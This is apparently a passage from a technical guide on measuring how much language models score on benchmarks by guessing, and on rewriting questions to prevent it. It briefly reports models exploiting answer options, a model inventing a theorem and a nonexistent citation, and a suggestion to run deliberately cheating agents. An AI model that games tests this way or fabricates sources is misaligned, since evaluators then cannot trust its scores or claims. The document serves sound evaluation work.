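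The filter is best at removing the problems that are easiest to guess. If the eight guesses are independent, it removes a problem with guess rate *g* with probability 1 − (1 − *g*)⁸. That is 90% when *g* is 1/4 but only 34% when *g* is 5%, so about two thirds of the problems with a 5% guess rate remain. On a hard test, even that rate can be enough for lucky guesses to outnumber real solutions. The guesses may also not be independent. A model set to always give its most likely answer will make the same guess all eight times, so the filter will remove no more problems than it would with one guess.

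The filter also misses low-effort strategies that need a little reasoning. A model that must answer immediately probably won't spot the pattern that gives away the answer to the Olympiad tiling problem. A tester can cover this case by letting the model reason briefly and telling it to guess from patterns instead of deriving the answer. This may be the only version of the filter available for some models, since reasoning can't always be turned off, and Ovcharov couldn't turn it off for GPT-5.6.

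### Training a classifier on the options

A model that sees only the options has to find the cues by itself, and may do much better after training on examples. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the correct option without ever seeing the question. If a benchmark had its own training set, they used that. Otherwise they randomly split the test set in half, trained on one half and measured accuracy on the other.

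| Benchmark | Chance | Trained classifier | Accuracy after correction for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |

The last column applies the classical correction for guessing to Chandak and colleagues' figures. The correction makes benchmarks with different numbers of options easier to compare. For MMMU-Pro, the classifier had neither the question nor the image.

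Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that picking the odd one out among the options worked well on the original TruthfulQA, so the benchmark's creators released TruthfulQA v2, which has only one wrong option per question. This removed the odd one out but left other differences between true and false options. GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag, was also only a partial fix. A model that read only the options did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier did better, scoring 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

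MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, which should have lowered the guess rate from 25% to 10%. But the trained classifier's score rose slightly, from 39% to 41%. Most of the added options came from a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, while the correct answers mostly came from people. A classifier that learns to recognise the machine-written options can discard them and choose among the original four, where it would score about 39%. The measured 41% fits this explanation well but doesn't prove it, because the two benchmarks contain different questions.

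Some machine-written options are also bad. In the BenchMarker audit, 7% of MMLU questions and 17% of MMLU-Pro questions had an implausible wrong option, while 10% of MMLU questions and 22% of MMLU-Pro questions had more than one correct option. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes, and the answer marked correct is "zero", but "does not change" is listed as a wrong option. A second correct option lowers scores for a reason unrelated to ability. The classifier does even better, at 61%, on an imitation of MMLU in which a language model wrote the questions and all the options.

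Chandak and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds. A classifier finds only some of the differences between correct and wrong options, and a larger model, or one trained on more examples, could find others. On MMLU-Pro, the same Qwen model scored 23% when they asked it to choose before any training and 41% after training, so the 23% understated how well the answers can be guessed from the options.

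The figures are lower bounds on what somebody could get from the options alone. A particular model may get less from them, because it never trained on the benchmark and does not know its cues, or because it can see the question and does not need them. Some of the cues also reflect knowledge, since a statement can be recognisably false whatever the question was. The classifier is therefore best for judging the benchmark, while running the tested model on the options alone is best for judging its score. Chandak and colleagues' remedy is to drop the options and have a language model compare free-form answers with the reference answer.

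### Reading transcripts for signs of guessing

All of these checks measure what a model could do by guessing. A transcript, the record of a model's reasoning and actions during a test, may show what it actually did. Mohl and colleagues wrote a scale for scoring transcripts, to be used by people or by a language model acting as a scanner:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The task or the range of possible answers makes a correct guess extremely unlikely. |
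| 1 | Guessing is possible in principle but unrealistic in practice. |
| 2 | There are so few possible answers that random or partly informed guessing could noticeably raise the pass rate. |
| 3 | The model clearly guessed or inferred the answer instead of doing the task, and this was enough to get it right. |

Readers look for hints in the prompt, conclusions drawn from irrelevant information, and remarks in which the model admits to guessing. A score of 2 depends only on the question, so a guessable task gets it even if the model did all the work. A score of 3 requires evidence of what the model did. Mohl and colleagues found that asking whether a task is guessable and what the model did at the same time confused their scanners, and suggest a separate scanner for each.

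The better scanner for guessing, based on GPT-5.4, flagged 93% of the transcripts that people had scored 2 or 3 and 14% of those with lower scores. A scanner based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same instructions, flagged 44% and 6%, respectively. These estimates come from 79 transcripts, and the people scoring them could see the scanners' output, which may have influenced their scores. So a scanner is useful for choosing which transcripts a person should read, but the person should make the final decision.

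A transcript with no sign of guessing is weaker evidence than an admission of guessing, because a model can guess without saying so. An honest attempt also doesn't show how well a lazier one would have done. Mohl and colleagues suggest running agents that deliberately try to cheat, which would expose weaknesses that honest attempts miss. For written solutions, a scanner can check for shortcuts that replace an essential derivation, as in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026).

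### Removing the questions that a model can guess

The obvious fix is to delete the questions a model can answer blind. Ovcharov tried this with the Ukrainian examination, removing every question that Haiku 4.5 had answered correctly at least five times out of eight without seeing it. A model choosing at random would be right at least five times on 2.7% of the questions. The filter kept 8,128 questions, or 67.8% of the total.

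On these questions, Haiku's own options-only accuracy fell to 20.4%. Other models did much better:

| Model | Options-only accuracy on the kept questions | Expected from position habit | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | +3.1 |
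| Claude Haiku 4.5 (used for the filter) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

Ovcharov tested 18 models besides Haiku. Only the top four in the table scored more than about three points above what their position habits alone would produce. The filter therefore seemed to work for most of the models, but it failed for the strongest ones, which are usually the models a tester most wants to measure. If GPT-5.6 can guess 51.5% of the answers, a correct answer from it has a likelihood ratio of less than 2, instead of the 4 expected from a four-option question.

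The filter found questions that were easier to guess. On a sample of the deleted questions, 11 of 12 other models scored between 52% and 79% when shown only the options. But the filter could only find cues that Haiku could use. It also kept the questions on which Haiku's preferred option was wrong, so Haiku scored below chance on those that remained. Models that shared Haiku's preferences made some of the same mistakes. GPT-5.6 agreed with Haiku's options-only choices less often than nearly all the other models did, so the filter lowered its accuracy less.

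With eight tries per question, which questions survive the filter also depends heavily on luck. If a model guesses a question correctly half the time, there is a 64% chance that it will get four or fewer of the eight tries right and the question will survive. Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting that fewer questions will remain. Even then, the tester has to repeat the options-only check whenever a stronger model is released.

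### What to publish, and how many trials to run

A tester who publishes a score should put these figures beside it:

1. The score from the best constant answer, chosen on different questions from the ones used to score it.
2. For closed-choice formats, the tested model's own options-only accuracy, together with what its position habit would earn. A trained classifier's accuracy is worth adding once per benchmark.
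3. The model's score without the passage, image or data, if the questions come with any.
4. For exact-value formats, the share of immediate answers that are correct, with the number of tries per question and the model's randomness setting.
5. The number of transcripts read, who or what read them, and how many showed guessing.

The highest measured guess rate is the safest one to use in the likelihood ratio, since a solver can choose its best strategy. If the tester suspects that some of the blind successes came from real knowledge, it is better to report both figures than to subtract an estimate of how many did.

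The number of trials depends on the claim. If the true guess rate is *g*, the chance of seeing no correct guesses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *g*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below some limit, the tester needs enough trials to bring this under 5% at that limit:

| Claimed guess rate | Trials needed, all of them wrong |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 1/1000 | 2,995 |

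Mohl and colleagues apply the same calculation to transcripts. To rule out guessing in more than 5% of them, a reader who never misses a case must find no guessing in 59 transcripts, or in 119 if the reader misses half the cases.

When some guesses are correct, the tester has to estimate the rate instead. If the rate is near 25%, 400 questions give a margin of error of about four percentage points, and a margin of two takes about 1,800. Ovcharov first tested the filtered questions on a sample of 400, where nine models appeared to guess at random. Only the full set of 8,128 showed that their scores mostly reflected a habit of favoring certain answer positions, and that one of them, DeepSeek R1, also gained a little from the options.

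When each trial uses a different question, these numbers apply to the average guess rate across the test. Making the same claim about a single question takes the same number of independent tries on that question, so eight wrong guesses show only that its guess rate is probably below about 31%.

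## Rewriting multiple-choice and yes/no questions

A tester whose questions are too easy to guess can often rewrite them instead of deleting them. Multiple-choice options give a blind guess a fair chance of being right, and they show the correct answer to a solver who might never have found it. If a question asked for a prime factor of RSA-260 and offered four candidates, a solver could find the right one with three divisions instead of years of computation. A hundred candidates would make a lucky guess unlikely, but a computer could still try them all in under a second.

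### How much the options help

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured this help for 27 language models on 15 benchmarks. In one format, a model saw the question and its options and reasoned step by step before choosing. In another, it saw only the question and had to produce its own answer. They define a model's exploitation of the options as

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT(k − 1)/k

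where A_MC is its accuracy with the options, A_FT is its accuracy in free text without them, and k is the number of options. A model that knows a share A_FT of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest would score A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k, and E is the amount by which the real score exceeds this. For example, OpenAI's o3 got 77% right without options. Blind guessing on the remaining questions, with four options each, would raise that to 83%, so only a score above 83% would count as exploitation.

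Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and the gap was even larger for reasoning models. Blind guessing can't explain so large a gap. A model might also work out a slightly wrong answer and pick the nearest option, but for reasoning models this accounted for only about 23% of the questions they got right with the options and wrong without them. Strict grading may explain some of the gap, since the free-text grader marked answers wrong for incorrect extra decimal places.

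The table lists six ways to rewrite a four-option question, from the lightest change to the heaviest.

| Rewrite | Chance that a blind guess is right | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add options | 1/10 with ten, 1/100 with a hundred | Plausible wrong options are hard to write |
| Add "none of the above" | Still 1/4 | Suits only questions with one exact answer |
| Require the same answer in all four rotations of the options | 1/256 | Four runs per question |
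| Show the options only after the reasoning | Still 1/4 | Two steps, and some models can't stop reasoning |
| Pool the options of five questions | 1/20 per question, about 5 in 10 million for all five | Needs groups of related questions |
| Remove the options | Depends on the question | Many questions don't survive, and grading is harder |

### More options

If extra options only made blind guessing harder, accuracy on questions with k options would be a + (1 − a)/k, where a is the share of questions the model can answer without guessing. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a test of intuition about training neural networks, found that this formula fitted the accuracy of four models well as the number of options rose from one to ten. Under the formula, a model with a = 40% scores 55% with four options, 46% with ten and just under 41% with a hundred.

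Using ten options therefore removes most of the points won by guessing, but adding more still matters on a very hard test. If a model can solve only 2% of the questions and guesses on the rest, guesses make up 83% of its correct answers with ten options and 33% with a hundred.

The formula assumes that every wrong option is as tempting as the right one to a solver who doesn't know the answer. The trained classifier's score suggested that the machine-written options in MMLU-Pro don't meet this assumption. Raman and colleagues also found that reasoning models gained more from MMLU-Pro's options alone than other models gained from MMLU's, after adjusting for the number of options.

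Very long lists of options can also make models less accurate. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, Lee and Son (2026) asked models to find the one sentence with a spelling or spacing error in a list of Korean sentences. They used the same 30 faulty sentences at every list length, and made 1,000 random lists for each sentence at each length. In the harder version, EXAONE-4.0-32B fell from 81% with four options to 14% with a hundred, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 99% to 86%.

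EXAONE's score fell from 75% to 13% even after correcting for guessing, so fewer lucky guesses can't explain the drop. A small error rate could explain much of it. A model that wrongly suspects 2% of correct sentences would avoid false alarms on 94% of four-option questions but only 14% of hundred-option questions. Some models also stopped comparing the sentences properly. HyperCLOVA X Think chose one of the first ten options 53 percentage points more often than it should have. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that accuracy kept falling on lists of up to 640 options, whatever reasoning strategy the model used. A model may therefore score low on a very long list because it has trouble with the list, even if it knows the answer.

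### "None of the above"

A tester can replace the correct answer with "none of the other answers", so that a solver who picks the most plausible of the other options gets the question wrong. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, did this to 13,346 MMLU questions, and models lost an average of 57% of their original accuracy. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66% to 9%, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing.

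When this rewrite is used alone, a model can earn full marks by always choosing the new option. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models after making several changes to exam questions. Only MediPhi-Instruct improved on the Polish exams, and it did so because it chose "none of the answers is correct" too often.

Raman and colleagues avoided the problem by making "none of the above" correct in 1/k of the questions and using it to replace a wrong option in the others, so always choosing it earns only 1/k. This change also weakened the clues in the options. When models saw only the options, reasoning models' lead over other models shrank from 12.6 percentage points to 5.3. Reasoning models chose "none of the above" 56% of the time, although it was correct only 25% of the time, and they often reasoned that the question was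 a trick.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the lost accuracy as a sign of memorisation, but rejecting every option is also a separate skill. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models in *None of the Above, Less of the Right* and found a large drop when "none of the above" was the correct answer, but little change when it was a wrong option. The drop was 20% in high-school mathematics and 66% in business ethics. A solver can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem and see that it is missing, whereas an ethics question often asks for the best of several imperfect answers.

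Even in mathematics, models choose wrong options on questions they can normally answer. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) removed the correct option from 1,118 MMLU-Pro mathematics questions. Models were told to abstain if no option was valid and that a wrong choice would lose a point. On questions that a model had answered correctly in every earlier run, GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 19% of the time. Changing the size of the penalty made almost no difference. The models may have reached some of their earlier correct answers by eliminating options, but they may also have chosen a listed option after calculating a different answer. A tester therefore can't attribute the whole drop in accuracy to guessing.

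The question also needs a single exact answer. Tam and colleagues give the example of a question about the stages of an unborn animal's development, where "an embryo" becomes a defensible choice if "a fetus" is removed from the options. They judged about 73% of MMLU's science and mathematics questions suitable, but only 50% of those in the social sciences.

### The same answer every time

A tester can ask a four-option question four times, rotating the options by one place each time, and give credit only if all four answers are correct. If the solver guesses blindly and independently each time, its chance of getting credit falls from 1/4 to 1/256. A solver that always answers A also fails, because the correct option is in first place only once.

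A solver can still pass if it has memorised the answer or guesses from the wording of the options. A solver that guesses this way chooses the same option whatever its position, as Claude Haiku 4.5 often did on the Ukrainian judges' examination.

Adding and removing wrong options makes the test harder to pass. Cavalin and colleagues gave a model credit for a medical question only if it answered all 26 variants correctly. GPT-4o's score fell from 85% on the original questions to 73%, while the score of MedLlama3, a smaller medical model, fell from 74% to 18%.

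Requiring every version to be correct also penalises solvers who do the work. A solver that gets each version right 95% of the time, independently, passes all four rotations 81% of the time but all 26 variants only 26% of the time. A lower pass mark reduces this problem. When Cavalin and colleagues required only 80% of the variants to be correct, GPT-4o scored 84% and MedLlama3 scored 49%. The cost of running the model is proportional to the number of versions, so the four rotations are usually the better choice for a tester mainly concerned about lucky guesses and a habit of picking certain positions.

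### Reasoning before the options appear

None of these changes stops a solver from trying each option in turn. To prevent that, the tester can present the question alone, let the model reason to an answer, and only then show the options and ask for a single letter with no further reasoning. A model that failed to find the answer still has a 1/4 chance of guessing correctly, but it can't use the options to work it out.

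Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores still predicted free-text performance well when the reasoning came first. The method also keeps grading simple, because the model matches its own answer to a letter.

The second step must not involve reasoning, but many reasoning models can't turn theirs off. Qwen3 models can, and Raman and colleagues found that they gained more from reasoning over the question and options together than any non-reasoning model did. The second step can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. After reasoning to the right answer, Qwen2.5-32B chose a wrong option 67.5% of the time, while Llama 3 8B did so less than 1% of the time. Raman and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the accuracy of the reasoning separately from that of the final selection.

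### Pooling the options of several questions

Suppose a reading test has five questions about the same passage, each with four options. A tester can shuffle all 20 options into one list and ask the model to assign a different option to each question. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) calls this answer pooling. It needs no new questions or options, and the original answer key still works.

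A blind guesser has 20 choices for the first question, 19 for the second, and so on down to 16 for the fifth, which makes 1,860,480 possible assignments. For N questions and M pooled options, the chance of getting the whole group right is

(M − N)!/M!

Here that is about 5 in 10 million, compared with 1 in 1,024 when the five questions are separate.

A guesser who reads the options can do much better than this. If one question asks who wrote a letter and another asks when, the guesser can easily tell which options belong to which question. A guesser who could sort every option perfectly would have four choices per question and a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all five right. Models sort the options well. On QuALITY, a benchmark with long reading passages, between 82% and 97% of their choices came from the question's own four options, compared with 20% for random choice.

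Pooling lowered every model's score on all eight benchmarks. Eltahir and colleagues call the lost accuracy "elimination credit", because they attribute it to models choosing the least implausible of a question's original four options. These are some of their results on QuALITY:

| Model | Separate questions | Pooled options | Credit lost (percentage points) | Pool with unrelated wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
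| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 3.2 | 98.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.3% | 74.6% | 11.7 | 91.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6% | 56.2% | 20.4 | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 46.7% | 23.7 | 76.1% |

Weaker models lost the most, so the separate questions had made them look closer to the strongest model than they were.

The last column is a control in which Eltahir and colleagues kept the list the same length but replaced the wrong options with correct answers to questions about other passages. Every text model then did at least as well as it had on the separate questions, so the lower scores weren't caused by having to read a long list and fill in five answers.

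The control doesn't prove that all of the lost credit came from elimination, because unrelated options are much easier to reject. When Gemini 3.6 Flash chose one of a question's own four options, it was right 90% of the time, almost matching its 92% on separate questions. Most of its loss came from choosing options that belonged to other questions, which is more like the trouble models had with a hundred Korean sentences.

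A pooled option may also correctly answer more than one question. A check using three of the tested models flagged 7.5% of the QuALITY questions for this problem. The tester should remove such groups. Eltahir and colleagues turned off reasoning where they could, so a model that reasons at length may lose less.

### Removing the options

The biggest change is to remove the options and have the model write its own answer. Many questions can't be used this way. "Which of the following is a mammal?" makes no sense without a list, and other questions have several good answers unless the options rule some out. Raman and colleagues removed MMLU-Pro questions that referred to their options or ended in mid-sentence, which left 7,130 of 12,032. Their text search probably discarded some usable questions, and it couldn't detect whether the rest had only one correct answer. Chandak and colleagues had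 people check for that as well. They discarded more than half of their questions, and science and mathematics made up a larger share of those that remained.

A program can usually compare numbers and formulas with the reference answer. For answers in words, Chandak and colleagues use answer matching. The tested model gets only the question. A second model then gets the question, the reference answer and the tested model's response, and checks whether the response means the same thing as the reference answer. The second model doesn't need to be able to answer the question itself.

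They tested this on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check. They graded one model's responses in several ways and measured each method's agreement with the program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Grading method | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|
| Answer matching with DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
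| Answer matching with Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 judging the response without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Asking the tested model whether each option is true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

In 85% of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with the program, it gave credit for a problem the model couldn't solve in free text. The true/false method gave nearly the right total, about 50% against 52% for answer matching, but it often credited the wrong problems. A test can therefore produce a plausible overall score and still be poor evidence about any one answer.

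People first selected questions with a single clear answer from MMLU-Pro and the graduate-level science benchmark GPQA Diamond. On these questions, the better matching models agreed with human graders about as well as the human graders agreed with each other. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could get the matcher to accept a vague answer or a list of several answers. Lasik and colleagues had less success with open-ended versions of the Polish medical questions, where their model grader's agreement with medical experts was only 0.65 on a similar scale. Some responses answered a reasonable reading of the question that the examiners hadn't intended, and others were less specific than the official answer.

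Answer matching is unsuitable when a question has many correct answers. Suppose a question asks for a graph that contains a loop, and the reference answer is a triangle. A square is also correct, but it doesn't match the triangle. Even if the response is the reference graph with its points relabelled, detecting this can be much harder than finding a loop. The tester should use a verifier that checks for the requested property directly.

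When an exam question's options are combinations such as "statements 1, 3 and 4", a simpler change is to ask for the set of true statements instead. Lasik and colleagues give credit only if the whole set is correct. With five statements, this lowers the chance that a blind guess is correct from 1/5 to 1/32, and an ordinary answer key is enough for grading.

### Yes/no questions

A yes/no question has a guess rate of at least 1/2, because one of the two answers must be at least as likely as the other. A tester can lower this rate by adding a near-identical question with the opposite answer and giving credit only if the solver gets both right. For example, the tester could pair "Is 8051 prime?" (no) with "Is 8053 prime?" (yes). A solver that calls every odd number of this size composite would usually be right on single questions but would fail every such pair.

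If a guesser can't tell the two questions apart and answers "yes" with probability p each time, its chance of getting both right is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. The tester should ask the questions in separate conversations, because a guesser that sees both and realises that the answers differ has a 1/2 chance of getting both right.

The same idea works for multiple-choice questions. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a language model makes a small change to a question so that a different existing option becomes correct. A solver that guesses from the options alone has no basis for changing its choice, and the same choice can't be right for both versions. The tester still has to confirm both answers, because the rewriting model may make a mistake.

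Other rewrites require an answer with more than one bit of information. If the original question is whether a claim holds in every case, the tester can ask which cases fail. If the answer is "yes" because some object exists, the tester can ask for that object.

The original question in this worked example is "Can you make exactly 200 by adding some of the numbers 13, 29, 38, 46, 57, 64, 71 and 92, using each at most once?"

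| Question | Correct answer | Chance of guessing it |
|---|---|---|
| Can you make 200? | Yes | 1/2 with a coin toss |
| Can you make 200? Separately, can you make 199? | Yes, no | 1/4 with two coin tosses, 0 by always saying yes |
| Which totals from 195 to 204 are impossible? | 199 and 204 | 1/1024 with a coin toss for each total, 1/45 for a guesser who assumes that exactly two are impossible |
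| Which of the numbers add up to 200? | 13, 38, 57 and 92 | 1/256 with a random selection |

"Yes" is a better guess for the original question than the first row suggests, because eight of the ten totals from 195 to 204 are possible. The third version is the hardest to guess by tossing coins, but a sensible assumption about the answer makes it more than twenty times easier. The tester also has to go through all 256 selections to find the reference answer for this version.

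The last version needs no reference answer, since anybody can check a solver's answer by adding four numbers. With 20 seven-digit numbers and a single correct selection, the chance of guessing that selection would be about one in a million. But this version works only for totals that are possible. A solver who says 199 is impossible has no selection to show, so the tester would need a different kind of evidence.

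### When multiple choice is good enough

Multiple choice saves less money than it seems to, though low cost is one of the usual arguments for it, along with exact grading and a roughly correct ranking of models. When Chandak and colleagues evaluated 17 models, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses to multiple-choice questions and those responses made up most of the cost. With free-text questions, the tester also doesn't have to write wrong options.

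Exact grading is a stronger argument for multiple choice. The grader only has to compare the model's letter with the stored one, so a vague but persuasive answer can't earn credit. Chandak and colleagues therefore suggest reporting multiple-choice scores beside answer-matching scores. A model that does well only on answer matching would then raise suspicion.

There is good evidence that multiple choice can rank models. Fei and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to produce a ranking that had a correlation of 0.92 with one from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses. They used models' preferences among all the options, so ordinary scores may rank models less well. In the pooling experiments, the correlation between rankings before and after pooling was 0.87 to 0.97 on text, but only 0.65 to 0.82 on images and video. When Chandak and colleagues removed the options,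 several models' places in the ranking changed significantly.

Options can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), five small models answered questions without options and then answered multiple-choice versions of the ones they had got right. They chose correctly only 52% of the time, and nearly all the wrong options they chose were better-known names than the correct answer. A correction for guessing would lower these scores further.

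Multiple choice suits tasks that consist of choosing, such as picking the better of two drafts. Balepur and colleagues estimate that only about 7% of requests in one collection of ChatGPT conversations are of this kind. For other tasks, multiple choice is reasonable for comparing models that differ widely in ability, on questions that most of them can answer. But it is poor evidence that a model solved a particular hard problem. To show that, the tester should remove the options, or at least hide them until the model has committed to an answer.

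## Asking for an exact value from a large answer space

Removing the options lowers the guess rate only if the answer is hard to guess. The smallest number of colours needed to colour the Petersen graph is an exact value, but a solver who knows a little about graphs only has to choose between 3 and 4. A designer can often rewrite such a question so that the answer is a large integer, a decimal with many digits or a formula with several parameters. Ideally, an error in any step of the derivation changes the answer.

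### From a theorem to a question

Most theorems don't state a numerical result. *RealMath* (2025), a benchmark of questions derived from research-level theorems, includes instructions for choosing theorems that can yield a numerical answer and rewording them as questions. The answer must be unique, so "if X holds, then Y holds" becomes a question about Y, not X, because other conditions might also lead to Y. The instructions exclude bounds such as *n* ≥ 5. They also exclude "prove that" questions, because these give the answer away. If a theorem describes the solutions of an equation, the question can ask how many there are.

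If the result is an object, the designer can add conditions until only one object qualifies, and then ask for a number computed from it. In one of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems*, the public samples from its benchmark of very hard mathematics, the solver must find a polynomial *p* of degree 19 for which the curve *p*(*x*) = *p*(*y*) splits into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. Many polynomials do this, so the problem also requires *p* to be odd and to have real coefficients, a leading coefficient of 1 and a linear coefficient of −19. Only one polynomial meets all the conditions, and the solver must report *p*(19), which is 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179.

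Another sample asks for the proportion of primes with a certain property, multiplied by ten million and rounded down. The solver therefore needs seven correct decimals, and the grader only has to compare whole numbers.

A formula can be harder to guess than a single number, because it has to be right for every value of its parameters. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 research-level questions written by 49 mathematicians. One asks for a coefficient as a formula in two parameters, *r* and *m*, so finding the value for one particular *r* and *m* isn't enough to answer it.

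### The same problem at four sizes

Another of Epoch AI's sample problems shows how much the choice of one number can matter. In its intended form, the problem asks how many ways there are to choose four *n* × *n* matrices, counting two choices as the same if a change of coordinates turns one into the other. Each matrix multiplied by itself must give the identity matrix, written here as 1. Three of the six pairs must satisfy (*AB*)³ = 1, and the other three must satisfy *AB* = *BA*.

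When *n* is 1, the matrices are ordinary numbers, and each must be 1 or −1. The condition (*AB*)³ = 1 then forces *A* and *B* to be equal. It applies to three pairs that link all four numbers, so they are all 1 or all −1, and the answer is 2. A solver who picks 0, 1 or 2 at random is right a third of the time.

Larger matrices require some theory. The conditions are the ones that describe the rearrangements of five objects, and by a standard result, every valid choice of matrices breaks up into blocks of seven kinds, with sizes 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. Counting the choices is then like counting the ways to pay *n* cents with two kinds each of 1-cent, 4-cent and 5-cent coins and one kind of 6-cent coin.

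| *n* | Correct answer | Answer from a solver who overlooks one kind of 5-block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 18 | 16 |
| 1000 | 625,243,878,951 | About 18 billion |

The mistake in the last column has no effect on the two smallest versions. When *n* is 6, it changes the answer, but a guesser might try 16 or 18 anyway. Epoch AI uses *n* = 1000, which makes a blind guess hopeless but adds almost no work for a solver who has found the seven blocks, since a short program can count the coins. The problem still doesn't test whether the solver can prove that there are only seven kinds of block, which a solver can look up.

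### The rules in four benchmarks

| Benchmark | Permitted answers | Rule against guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks in Leipzig | A number, polynomial, counting function or formula | Somebody allowed several guesses, without working out details, should have no realistic chance |
| CritPt | Mostly numbers and symbolic expressions | The answer usually includes a quantity that depends on the details of the system |
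| Riemann-Bench | A unique closed form (an explicit expression) | None among its three listed requirements |
| FrontierMath | A Python object, often an integer or an algebraic expression | Less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly without doing the mathematics |

FrontierMath is the only one with a number in its rule. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, announced the 1% limit together with the first results, in which no model solved more than 2% of the problems. A 1% guess rate sounds low, but it isn't low enough for scores like these. If every problem had been right at the limit, about half of the correct answers behind a 2% score would have been guesses. (The limit is a maximum, and most of the problems were presumably much harder to guess than that.)

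According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model submits its answer as a short Python function that takes no input and returns the value. The function may run for up to 30 seconds, so the model can leave the final arithmetic to it.

The Leipzig rule is stricter about repeated guesses, but it was hard to follow. Stump and colleagues admit that several questions had very few possible answers, "which could be guessed rather easily". Contributors could submit a question only if at most three of five current models answered it correctly. This requirement removes many questions that are easy to guess, but one can still get through if two of the five models guess wrong.

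In *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) address a problem specific to physics: results often take values such as 0, 1/2 or π whatever the system. Some quantities are also "universal", or shared by systems with quite different microscopic details, so a solver can get them right after analysing the wrong system. CritPt's problems instead have answers that are decimals with several digits, large integers or expressions that depend on the dimension. When a yes/no question is unavoidable, it is grouped with others, and the model must get them all right.

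*RIEMANN-BENCH* (Garre, Knutsen and colleagues, 2026) put more effort into checking its answers, having two experts solve each of the 25 problems from scratch without seeing the author's solution. But a closed form isn't necessarily hard to guess. On the benchmark's sample problem, a model invented a theorem, attributed it to a nonexistent reference, and answered 2²⁹⁹, which has 91 digits but takes four characters to write. The answer was wrong, but a counting problem might well have an answer like that.

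### How a large answer space shrinks

The number of digits is therefore a poor measure of how hard an answer is to guess. The polynomial of degree 19 is a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial, and Chebyshev polynomials are common in mathematics. A solver who suspects this can compute all 25 digits of *p*(19) without proving that no other polynomial works. The guess rate is the chance that a solver thinks of Chebyshev polynomials, which may not be small for a broadly trained language model. Famous constants such as π are also easy to guess, even though they have infinitely many digits.

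A solver can also guess an answer from symmetry. Suppose the problem is to find the maximum of cos *A* + cos *B* + cos *C*, where *A*, *B* and *C* are the angles of a triangle. The angles are interchangeable, so a solver might try 60° for each, which gives the correct answer, 3/2. *SKYLENAGE Technical Report* (2025) describes models asserting a bound of 3/2 on a trigonometric question, in a discussion of correct answers that come from shortcuts. A designer can break the symmetry by asking for the maximum of 3 cos *A* + 4 cos *B* + 5 cos *C* instead. Three equal angles now give 6, but the true maximum is 769/120, or about 6.408.

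Many answers to contest problems are small whole numbers. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) sorted the answers to 7,399 training problems from the MATH set of competition problems by their form. Small integers made up 24% of them, with a guess rate of 4.76%, the same as for a blind choice among 21 numbers. About 56% of the problems had answers in categories with a guess rate above 0.5%, although people usually treat MATH as a test with open answers. A wrong derivation can also reach the right small integer by accident. In a 2024 discussion in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said he would happily give no points for an unproved answer to a proof question, especially if the answer was a small number.

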